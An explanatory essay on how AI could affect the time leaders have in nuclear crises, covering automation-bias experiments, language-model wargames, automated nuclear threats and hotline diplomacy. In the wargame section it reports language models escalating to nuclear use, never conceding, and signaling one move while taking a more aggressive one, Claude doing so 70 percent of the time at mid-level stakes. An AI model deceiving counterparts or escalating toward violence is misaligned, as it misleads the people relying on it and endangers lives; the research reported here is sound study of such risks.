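Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a government uses to oversee its nuclear weapons and order their use. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) divides it into four functions: monitoring the situation, deciding, carrying out the decision, and keeping control of the weapons day to day. A promise to keep AI out of the launch decision still allows its use in the other three functions.

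AI seems to have entered the nuclear command network only slowly so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The nuclear use they mention is cybersecurity for the command network. American policy in 2022 required a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

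But AI could influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear network. A president would also rely on conventional sensors and intelligence reports, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in those systems may give leaders false confidence in what they hear. The report on the Chinese ship shows how this could happen even with human officers in charge throughout. By the time the report reached them, it no longer looked like a chatbot's work.

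### Why there may be less room for diplomacy

Pessimists argue that competition could shorten the time leaders have in a crisis. If one side can find and strike targets in minutes, the other has to decide faster or risk losing its forces first. According to Horowitz, this pressure could spread from conventional to nuclear forces, because a government that feared losing a conventional war before its leaders could meet might adopt launch on warning or authorize local commanders to fire. Haste would also change how leaders decide, because people under time pressure rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning.

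Leaders may have more to read as well as less time. Slovic and Lin write that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can digest them. They imagine software that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who thinks they may be preparing for an attack. But the launchers may be leaving their base only because their owner fears one. If the official's government then disperses its own launchers, the other side's software will detect that too. This resembles Thomas Schelling's spiral of nervous radar operators, except that better sensors drive it instead of lower standards of evidence.

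Automation can also make it harder to tell what a rival means. In the Taiwan workshop, Chivvis and Kavanagh told the experts that China had removed people from part of its decision-making and relied on an AI system. The experts then struggled to interpret Chinese moves, because a reckless step might be a deliberate threat, a design choice or a malfunction. Leaders tend to assume that a rival's actions are more coordinated than they are, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did when local officers acted on their own. A government might exploit the confusion by announcing that a machine will retaliate, which makes its threat harder to doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. If such a threat fails to make the rival back down, there may be nobody left to negotiate with who can still call off the response.

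### The flash-war analogy

Some writers fear a "flash war," in which two sides' automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American stock indexes fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. One investor's program had sold a very large number of futures contracts without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another, and many other buyers withdrew. Each program followed its own rules, and nobody intended a crash.

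Automated systems that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when they interact. Neither side can rule this out by testing its own software, because the outcome also depends on the other side's software, which is secret.

But exchanges can pause a stock market and cancel trades. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, which they could do because all the traders used their systems and had accepted their rules. No one has that authority over two armed forces, and no one can cancel a strike after it happens. U Thant's appeal in 1962 worked only because Kennedy and Khrushchev both agreed to it. A government that pauses alone may lose its ships while the other side keeps firing.

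In other respects, war is less prone to a sudden spiral than trading is. Tanks, ships and aircraft take hours or days to move, which gives people time to intervene. Trading programs are also meant to trade all day, whereas most military systems spend their time monitoring. The analogy fits best where both sides' systems can act within seconds of each other, as in computer networks or among drones and air defenses at close range. The danger to diplomacy is that such an exchange could kill people before leaders knew about it, and the leaders would then face demands to retaliate.

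CSIS reviewed the claims about flash wars and found that they rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them. It also argues that software trained on past events would rate war as unlikely, because most extra surveillance flights and troop movements do not lead to one. This is a fair reply to the fear that such software would predict war on weak evidence. However, the same low estimate could cause it to miss a real attack, and a designer worried about surprise can always make it more sensitive to warning signs.

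### How AI could give time back

The case for AI rests on how much time people spend on routine work in a crisis. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it (CSIS). In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the collection time would leave more than five hours. Horowitz likewise argues that recognizing a missile launch faster "could buy back time" for a leader to think carefully. The gain in missile warning is a few minutes, but the gain in a crisis that lasts for days could be large.

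AI could also speed up some of diplomats' own work. Translation helped delay Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962, and a machine could now produce a draft translation in seconds. Sharing evidence with allies is also slow, because officials must work out which secrets they may disclose. Maven includes a language model that helps them search the disclosure rules. This kind of help doesn't leave anyone else with less time to respond, and allies who see the evidence on the first day can join the discussion before leaders make up their minds.

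Uncertainty about AI may also make governments more careful. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want weapons they can control, so both have reasons to keep unreliable software away from nuclear decisions. In crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, players who did not know how much AI their rival used made more diplomatic contact than players who knew. They wanted to talk directly to the people on the other side.

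The benefits also depend on how much people trust the software. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves. A warning crew that trusts the software too much might believe a false alarm, while one that trusts it too little might ignore a program that had correctly identified the alarm as false. Users learn how much to trust the software only through experience, and nuclear crises are too rare to provide much of it.

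### An AI adviser in the room

An AI assistant can slow a meeting down even when it produces advice quickly. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts an imaginary assistant that proposed military options and predicted the results, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the specialists at the table before trusting it. The delay could lose a government the initiative, but the questions might also expose a weak plan, as the attempts to draft a warning to Khrushchev did in 1962.

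An AI assistant could reduce groupthink by arguing against the preferred plan or raising options the group had dismissed. It could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might not dare to contradict it. The effect would probably depend on when leaders consulted it. If everyone heard its recommendation first, they might settle on it, but a group that had already written down its own views could use the assistant to test them.

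Who builds the assistant also matters. The Defense Department has more money for AI than the State Department, and its system might give more weight to military responses. Diplomats would have to argue against a recommendation that arrived sooner and in more detail than their own. If AI produces a strike plan in ten minutes while the State Department still needs two days to sound out a rival, officials may choose the strike simply because it is ready.

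### Keeping the time or spending it

A government that saves time can use it to deliberate or to act sooner. In the tank example, a defender whose staff works faster has four days to decide instead of two. It could spend the extra two days talking to the rival, or it could still decide after two days and send its reinforcements early. Sending them early might deter the attack, but it would also give the rival two fewer days to reconsider before troops faced each other at the border.

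In Iran, the United States used the saved time to strike faster. We can infer little from this about what governments would do in a crisis that had not yet become a war. American commanders were already fighting and did not want to give Iranian forces time to recover. Before a war began, the same government might have good reasons to wait.

How safe a government feels will probably influence its choice. Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces can survive an attack. He expects vulnerable countries such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Those countries might gain more time to talk from forces an enemy cannot find than from better software.

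A government's good intentions may not reassure its rival, because the rival can see how fast the government's forces could strike but not how long its leaders plan to deliberate. So a patient government with very fast weapons can still make its rival hurry.

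## What do experiments show about crises with deadlines or machine decisions?

Researchers can't rerun July 1914 with an earlier warning or October 1962 with advice from a chatbot, so they have tested smaller parts of the problem. They have measured how people respond to a machine's advice under time pressure, had language models play the leaders of rival countries, and tested whether a threat works better when a computer will carry it out.

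### People under time pressure

People in a hurry rely more on intuition. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, a review essay, explains that intuition works well for most everyday decisions but goes wrong in predictable ways when a choice depends on data.

Haste can also make people stop looking for options too soon. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders who are short of time tend to "lock in" on the first ideas raised, which hours of argument might have discredited. Kennedy's advisers at first favored an air strike, but they had days to reconsider.

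A coherent story can also be more persuasive than it should be. The review essay describes an experiment by Scott Plous in which people rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO as more likely than a nuclear war in general. The specific war can't be more likely, because the general case includes it, but a war with a cause is easier to imagine. A leader with no time to check a briefing may be especially prone to this mistake.

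Remedies for overconfidence include asking why one might be wrong and appointing someone to argue against the group. These take time, so the essay recommends practicing them before a crisis and making them standard procedure. But leaders can have time and still avoid disagreement. In 1980, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed sending a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and President Jimmy Carter held the decisive meetings when Vance was out of town or otherwise unavailable.

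This research gives good reason to think that haste makes judgment worse, but it does not show how much better a president would decide with 12 minutes instead of seven.

### Following a machine's advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy using three features, such as tail shape. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they played ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

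The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from an earlier survey in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

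Cadets also changed more of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

Both groups seemed to ignore good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure may be too high. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. However, their count for the public covers 1,592 trials, which is close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice. If 702 people played five easy rounds and received advice in 45 percent of them, there would be about 1,580. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have given the correct answer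 before they saw it.

Ignoring a machine can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The study cannot show that military training made the cadets more careful, because the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets were already better at the task. They scored 77 percent in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. Everyone had a time limit in the main rounds, so the results don't show how much time pressure mattered. The participants could also check the AI's advice against a picture of the aircraft, which a leader using software to judge whether a rival is bluffing could not do.

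### Language models as rival leaders

In 2020, RAND published an early wargame on machine speed, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Four years later, Rivera and colleagues replaced the players with language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions each day for 14 simulated days. All five models that Rivera's team tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

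In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Any action at the nuclear level, even a threat, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more violent, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident.

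Payne could measure deception because the experiment separated signals from actions. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had signaled 75 percent of the time, Claude 72 percent and Gemini 50 percent. Claude was reliable while the stakes were low, but when it chose mid-level actions, from nuclear demonstrations to a first limited strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude's signals would have misread it just as the crisis became dangerous.

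At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games played by AI models, and 76 percent of the games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The 95 percent figure is a share of games, not decisions, so a 40-turn game counted even if it had only one strike. AI Frontiers blurs this distinction when it describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time."

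Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step in the other two and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war, although some of the footnotes describe these two wars as choices too.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of choices. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of the 285 explicit warnings in the form "if you do this, we will do that."

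The rules help explain this. A side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and it won once its lead reached five points. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models could not reach a deal like the one over Cuba and Turkey, which gave each leader something he wanted. The scoring also discounted the most extreme nuclear threats until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one first. Payne's games are good evidence that these models would escalate in a contest that rewards escalation, but much weaker evidence that they would turn down a good offer, because the rules did not allow one.

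### What the deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The win–loss records in the table exclude games between two copies of the same model. On Payne's scale of actions, 0 is a return to the starting positions, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

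| Model | Wins–losses, open-ended | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

The deadline made a large difference only to GPT-5.2. It was restrained in games without a deadline, which its opponents exploited, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Its earlier caution had also misled its opponents. In another game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

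Payne measured the deadlines in turns, and nothing in the rules gave a model less time to reason on the last turn than on the first. The games therefore show what a model may do when it is losing and has one chance left, but not what happens when a leader has too little time to think.

The deadline games also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one, whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation," and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. The open-ended games were about alliances and a shifting balance of power. Payne acknowledges that these differences make it impossible to fully isolate the deadline's effect. A cleaner test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the "annihilation" scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back, but those rounds are not among the nine open-ended games.

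Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, came closer to such a test. He asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly it favored an invasion. He varied seven facts across five scenarios, including whether the opportunity to invade was "closing soon" or would last a year, and collected 64,000 answers. Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Saying that the opportunity was closing soon had a clear effect in only two of the five scenarios.

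The two findings are compatible. Chupilkin's model made one decision and had not yet lost anything, whereas GPT-5.2's position had often worsened for a dozen turns. A deadline may matter most to a player that expects to lose when the deadline arrives. Khrushchev was in that situation on October 27, 1962, and he gave way, but he had been offered terms he could accept.

### Making the models more cautious

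Elbaum and Panter tested whether changes that ordinary users could make, without retraining a model, would reduce escalation. They ran Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study. They scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran the simulation ten times for each change.

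They first lowered the model's "temperature," which controls how random its word choices are. Cutting it from 1 to nearly 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. They also added fewer than 50 words to instructions about 1,800 words long. Asking the model to write down ways of balancing its goals against the risks cut the score by 28 percent. Asking it to write about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

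The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Testing one small model in one scenario is weak support for that, but their results do show that a model's aggressiveness depends partly on how people set it up, so a careless or hawkish user could also make it more aggressive.

All eight countries in Elbaum and Panter's simulation received the same cautious instructions, so the study cannot show what happens when only one side is cautious. Payne's open-ended games give some idea. GPT-5.2 lost all four that it played against other models. When it played a copy of itself in a dispute about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. A government that tells its software to be patient may therefore want to know what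 instructions its rival's software has received. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a score could fall because a country had given up something important.

### Giving up time on purpose

A government can also try to gain an advantage by giving up its chance to reconsider. In the standard illustration, the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that handing the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable, because a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed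 it to.

The closest historical example, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, had a different purpose. It was meant to allow retaliation if an attack had killed the leaders, so it did not reduce the time living leaders had to decide. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, someone had to switch it on, and it then waited until radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Even then, an officer in a protected bunker made the final decision.

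The system in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments would act much earlier. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, and said whether Britain should join the attack anyway.

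| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39 percent either way | Yes, by 9 percentage points |

In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to attacking rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automated. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported an attack.

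The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more reluctant to attack without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. In a later article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the experiments as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to give in, but only the first of the three studies clearly found both.

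The experiments also left out a problem that a government making the threat would face. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would have to convince its rival that it had given up control and would not take it back. In the first study, participants were also told that a computer would make the final decision. The second study omitted that statement, partly because a real system might have an override, and the effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the theory, because an override weakens the threat even though it makes the system safer.

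Without an override, a leader cannot correct a mistake or accept an offer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, warns that a computer may act too quickly for anyone to notice its error. Unlike Perimeter, the system in the experiment would not wait for an explosion, so a false reading like the one from Norway's research rocket in 1995 could set it off. In the first study, automation raised the British public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by 13 percentage points, although members of Parliament saw no clear difference.

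With an automated threat in place, the risk also grows as talks continue. Suppose sensors have a 1 percent chance each day of producing a false alarm that looks like an attack. Over 13 days, the length of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 12 percent. If officers checked each alarm and caught nine out of ten errors, it would be about 1.3 percent. The growing risk takes away much of the benefit diplomats get from having more time.

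Even an offer the other side would accept might come too late. In 1962 Kennedy let some ships through the blockade and chose not to retaliate when the U-2 was shot down. A system with a fixed trigger could have made these exceptions only if someone had planned for them. If both sides automated their threats, neither could make an unplanned exception to avoid a conflict.

### From playing leaders to advising them

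AI Frontiers argues that we can learn little about real nuclear decisions from models playing heads of state, because no leader would hand such a choice to a machine or follow one against their own judgment. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by China's military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Payne also writes that nobody proposes letting language models make these decisions, and sees the games as more relevant to software that assesses a rival or helps choose targets.

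A model's moves in a game may differ from the advice it would give. Payne's models had to win a contest, whereas an official might ask for five options and the case against each, and could reject them all. But a model that never concedes in a game might also leave concessions off its list of options, and people in a hurry might not notice. Payne's results make this worth testing, but they can't show how often it would happen.

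Comparisons with people are more useful here, but Payne's games had no human players. He cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the scenario's wording heavily influenced them. But the experts had nothing at stake either. Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, and no simulation can reproduce that fear, so human players may also be more reckless in a game than in office.

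In the most relevant experiment, teams of officials would face the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and have different amounts of time to decide. Researchers could count the options each team discussed and check whether anyone noticed a bad recommendation. The West Point study comes closest, but its participants were identifying aircraft, and each question had a right answer. Officials who use a language model for advice can ask it for options that give the other side something. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that even a sentence or two of instructions could change what the model proposes.

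## Can hotlines and agreed rules give diplomats more time?

Governments have used agreements to gain time in three main ways: setting up faster lines of communication, making rules to prevent or explain alarming military activity, and giving up weapons that could strike with little warning. These agreements have worked best on practical matters such as avoiding collisions at sea, and worst when one government did not want to talk. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what would count as one.

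### The line between Washington and Moscow

After messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between their capitals, which opened on August 30. The line carried typed text between teleprinters, though films often show a red telephone, and its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each government wrote in its own language, so the other's translators could work from the exact words. On a telephone, a leader might have replied before the interpreter had worked out what the other leader meant.

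The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbors. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent planes toward the ship, and Soviet officers who saw them might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the planes were going and why, and Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt.

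Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, including military action, if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson's advisers checked the Russian text to make sure that it mentioned military action. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria while telling Kosygin that he was pressing Israel to stop, and a ceasefire took hold that day. The line let Johnson explain what he was doing while his fleet was still on its way, though it did not make either leader less forceful.

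Leaders did not always use the hotline. During the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev sent a letter through his ambassador in Washington warning that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own. American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide several hours before they delivered a reply. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, but Brezhnev refused. A fast message can correct a misunderstanding or reach a leader who is still undecided, but Brezhnev had already made up his mind.

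The closest precedent for an AI channel is a set of communication links that the United States and Russia established in 2013 for cyber incidents. The links were meant to clear up misunderstandings, but the Obama administration used one in October 2016 to make an accusation, warning Russia against interfering in the American election. It is hard to tell whether the warning changed anything.

### Rules for ships, exercises and launches

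An agreement can also save time by preventing incidents that leaders would otherwise have to discuss. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and planes from each side flew low over the other's decks. The American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. In either case, a captain who thought he was under attack would have had seconds to decide whether to fire.

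The two navies therefore negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which their governments signed in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships. Ships had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing, and each side had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval officers met every year to review violations. Because they discussed seamanship rather than blame, they could settle many complaints without involving their leaders.

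Dangerous encounters became less common, although other changes in relations during the 1970s probably helped. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, so it would not have protected the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. It also could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as those in February 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

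On land, the main difficulty was telling an exercise from an invasion. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, European countries, the United States and Canada had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A country that was still suspicious could demand an inspection, and its inspectors could enter within 36 hours. In the tank example, such a rule would shorten the defender's checking stage. An analyst who saw columns on the road could check whether anyone had announced them, and an unannounced column would be a much stronger warning than before. But a threshold based on troops would not have covered Able Archer 83, in which commanders mainly practiced sending orders.

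In February 2022 Ukraine used a successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near Ukraine's border. Russia was supposed to answer within 48 hours but did not. The agreement gave diplomats no way to stop the invasion, but Russia's silence gave Ukraine and its allies one more reason to expect it.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce test launches of their long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours in advance. Such notice can work even during a war. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic notice about 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving one. American crews could therefore expect the launch and did not have to judge from its heat alone whether a nuclear attack had begun. The notice also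 has to reach the people monitoring for launches, as Norway's rocket showed in 1995.

### Removing the fastest missiles

When a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, there is hardly time to send a message. A government can give its rival more time by getting rid of such missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The flight times below are rough because they depend on the missile's distance and path.

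| Weapon | Flight time | Did the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile between Russia and the United States | About 30 minutes | No |
| Missile from a submarine near the coast | About 12 minutes | No |
| Soviet SS-20 fired at Western Europe | About 10 to 15 minutes | Yes |
| American Pershing II fired from West Germany at the western Soviet Union | About 10 minutes or less | Yes |
| American ground-launched cruise missile | Two to three hours | Yes |

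In Bruce Blair's timeline, an American president's briefing ends ten minutes after a launch. If Soviet procedures took as long, Soviet leaders would have finished their briefing at about the moment a Pershing II landed. If the missile had come from the United States instead, they would have had another 20 minutes to decide and send orders.

Cruise missiles flew slowly, but they also flew low, so radar might not detect them until they were close. The treaty therefore improved warning by removing both missiles that arrived quickly and missiles that were hard to detect. Both countries could still attack with little warning, because they kept submarines that could fire from nearby. But submarines had posed that threat for years before the Pershings arrived, and Soviet leaders had particular reason to fear the Pershings, which were accurate and might destroy their command posts before they could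 meet.

The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the limits had never applied to China. The Oreshnik that hit Dnipro had a range the treaty would have banned. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, it took about 15 minutes to reach the city.

### When nobody answers

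On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. Three years earlier, the two countries had agreed to set up a presidential hotline, and their armed forces had a separate agreement to consult about safety at sea. But for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the ambassador delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

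The same thing happened in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defense minister, but China declined, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. American officials had been tracking the balloon for about a week by then, so there had been plenty of time to talk.

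Several explanations are plausible. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak until the party leadership has settled on a position, and a leader may refuse a call to show anger. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines encourage the United States to keep sending ships and planes close to China, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. On this view, a little uncertainty is useful because it makes American commanders careful.

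In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment commentary, Isaac Kardon warned that another collision like the one in 2001 would be "nearly impossible to deescalate" because both governments' positions on the surrounding sea and airspace had hardened. The two militaries have since resumed regular contact, and in November 2025 their officers met in Hawaii to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Such meetings can make a call more likely to go through because the officers will know each other, but leaders can still order them not to answer.

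### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan have a military hotline between their directors general of military operations, whose staffs usually speak every week, even in quiet times. In May 2025, the two nuclear-armed countries had a crisis that lasted for days, long enough for many calls on the hotline.

On April 22 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. India waited 15 days and then struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir early on May 7. Over the next three days, the two countries fought in the air and launched drones and missiles at each other's territory. Early on May 10 India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases.

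At 3:35 that afternoon, Indian time, the Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5:00. The two sides accused each other of violations within hours, but the ceasefire held. Once both governments wanted to stop, they could use the hotline to set a common deadline and order their forces to stop firing within 85 minutes.

The hotline had been much less useful three days earlier. The Indian general later said he had contacted his counterpart after the first strikes to explain that India had aimed only at militants, and that Pakistan had rebuffed him and promised a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had asked for a ceasefire after those strikes and Pakistan had refused to talk until it had retaliated. The accounts differ on what India wanted, but in both of them the line was working and Pakistan did not yet want to use it to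 stop the fighting.

Foreign governments filled part of the gap. American officials, including Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, spoke with leaders on both sides, and Saudi and Iranian ministers visited the region. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and has since said that he brought it about, partly by threatening to restrict trade. Pakistan thanked him, but India insists that the two armies arranged the ceasefire directly, that Pakistan asked for it, and that trade never came up.

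India has long opposed outside mediation over Kashmir, so it has a reason to play down the American role, while Trump has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. The calls certainly took place and the generals certainly set the terms, but nobody can establish from the public record whether Pakistan would have called that afternoon without American pressure. By then each government could also tell its public that it had hit the other hard, which may have mattered more than any message. If so, the first three days gave the leaders a way to stop, but also greatly increased the risk of nuclear war.

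### What the United States and China have agreed about AI

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would discuss AI, but the Carnegie Endowment noted that they did not specify what form the discussions would take. Officials met once in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, the two presidents stated that humans must control nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to check compliance.

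Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, with little result. China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no time frame, and the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Next Web reported that the governments had talked about "guardrails" without agreeing on the record what these would cover.

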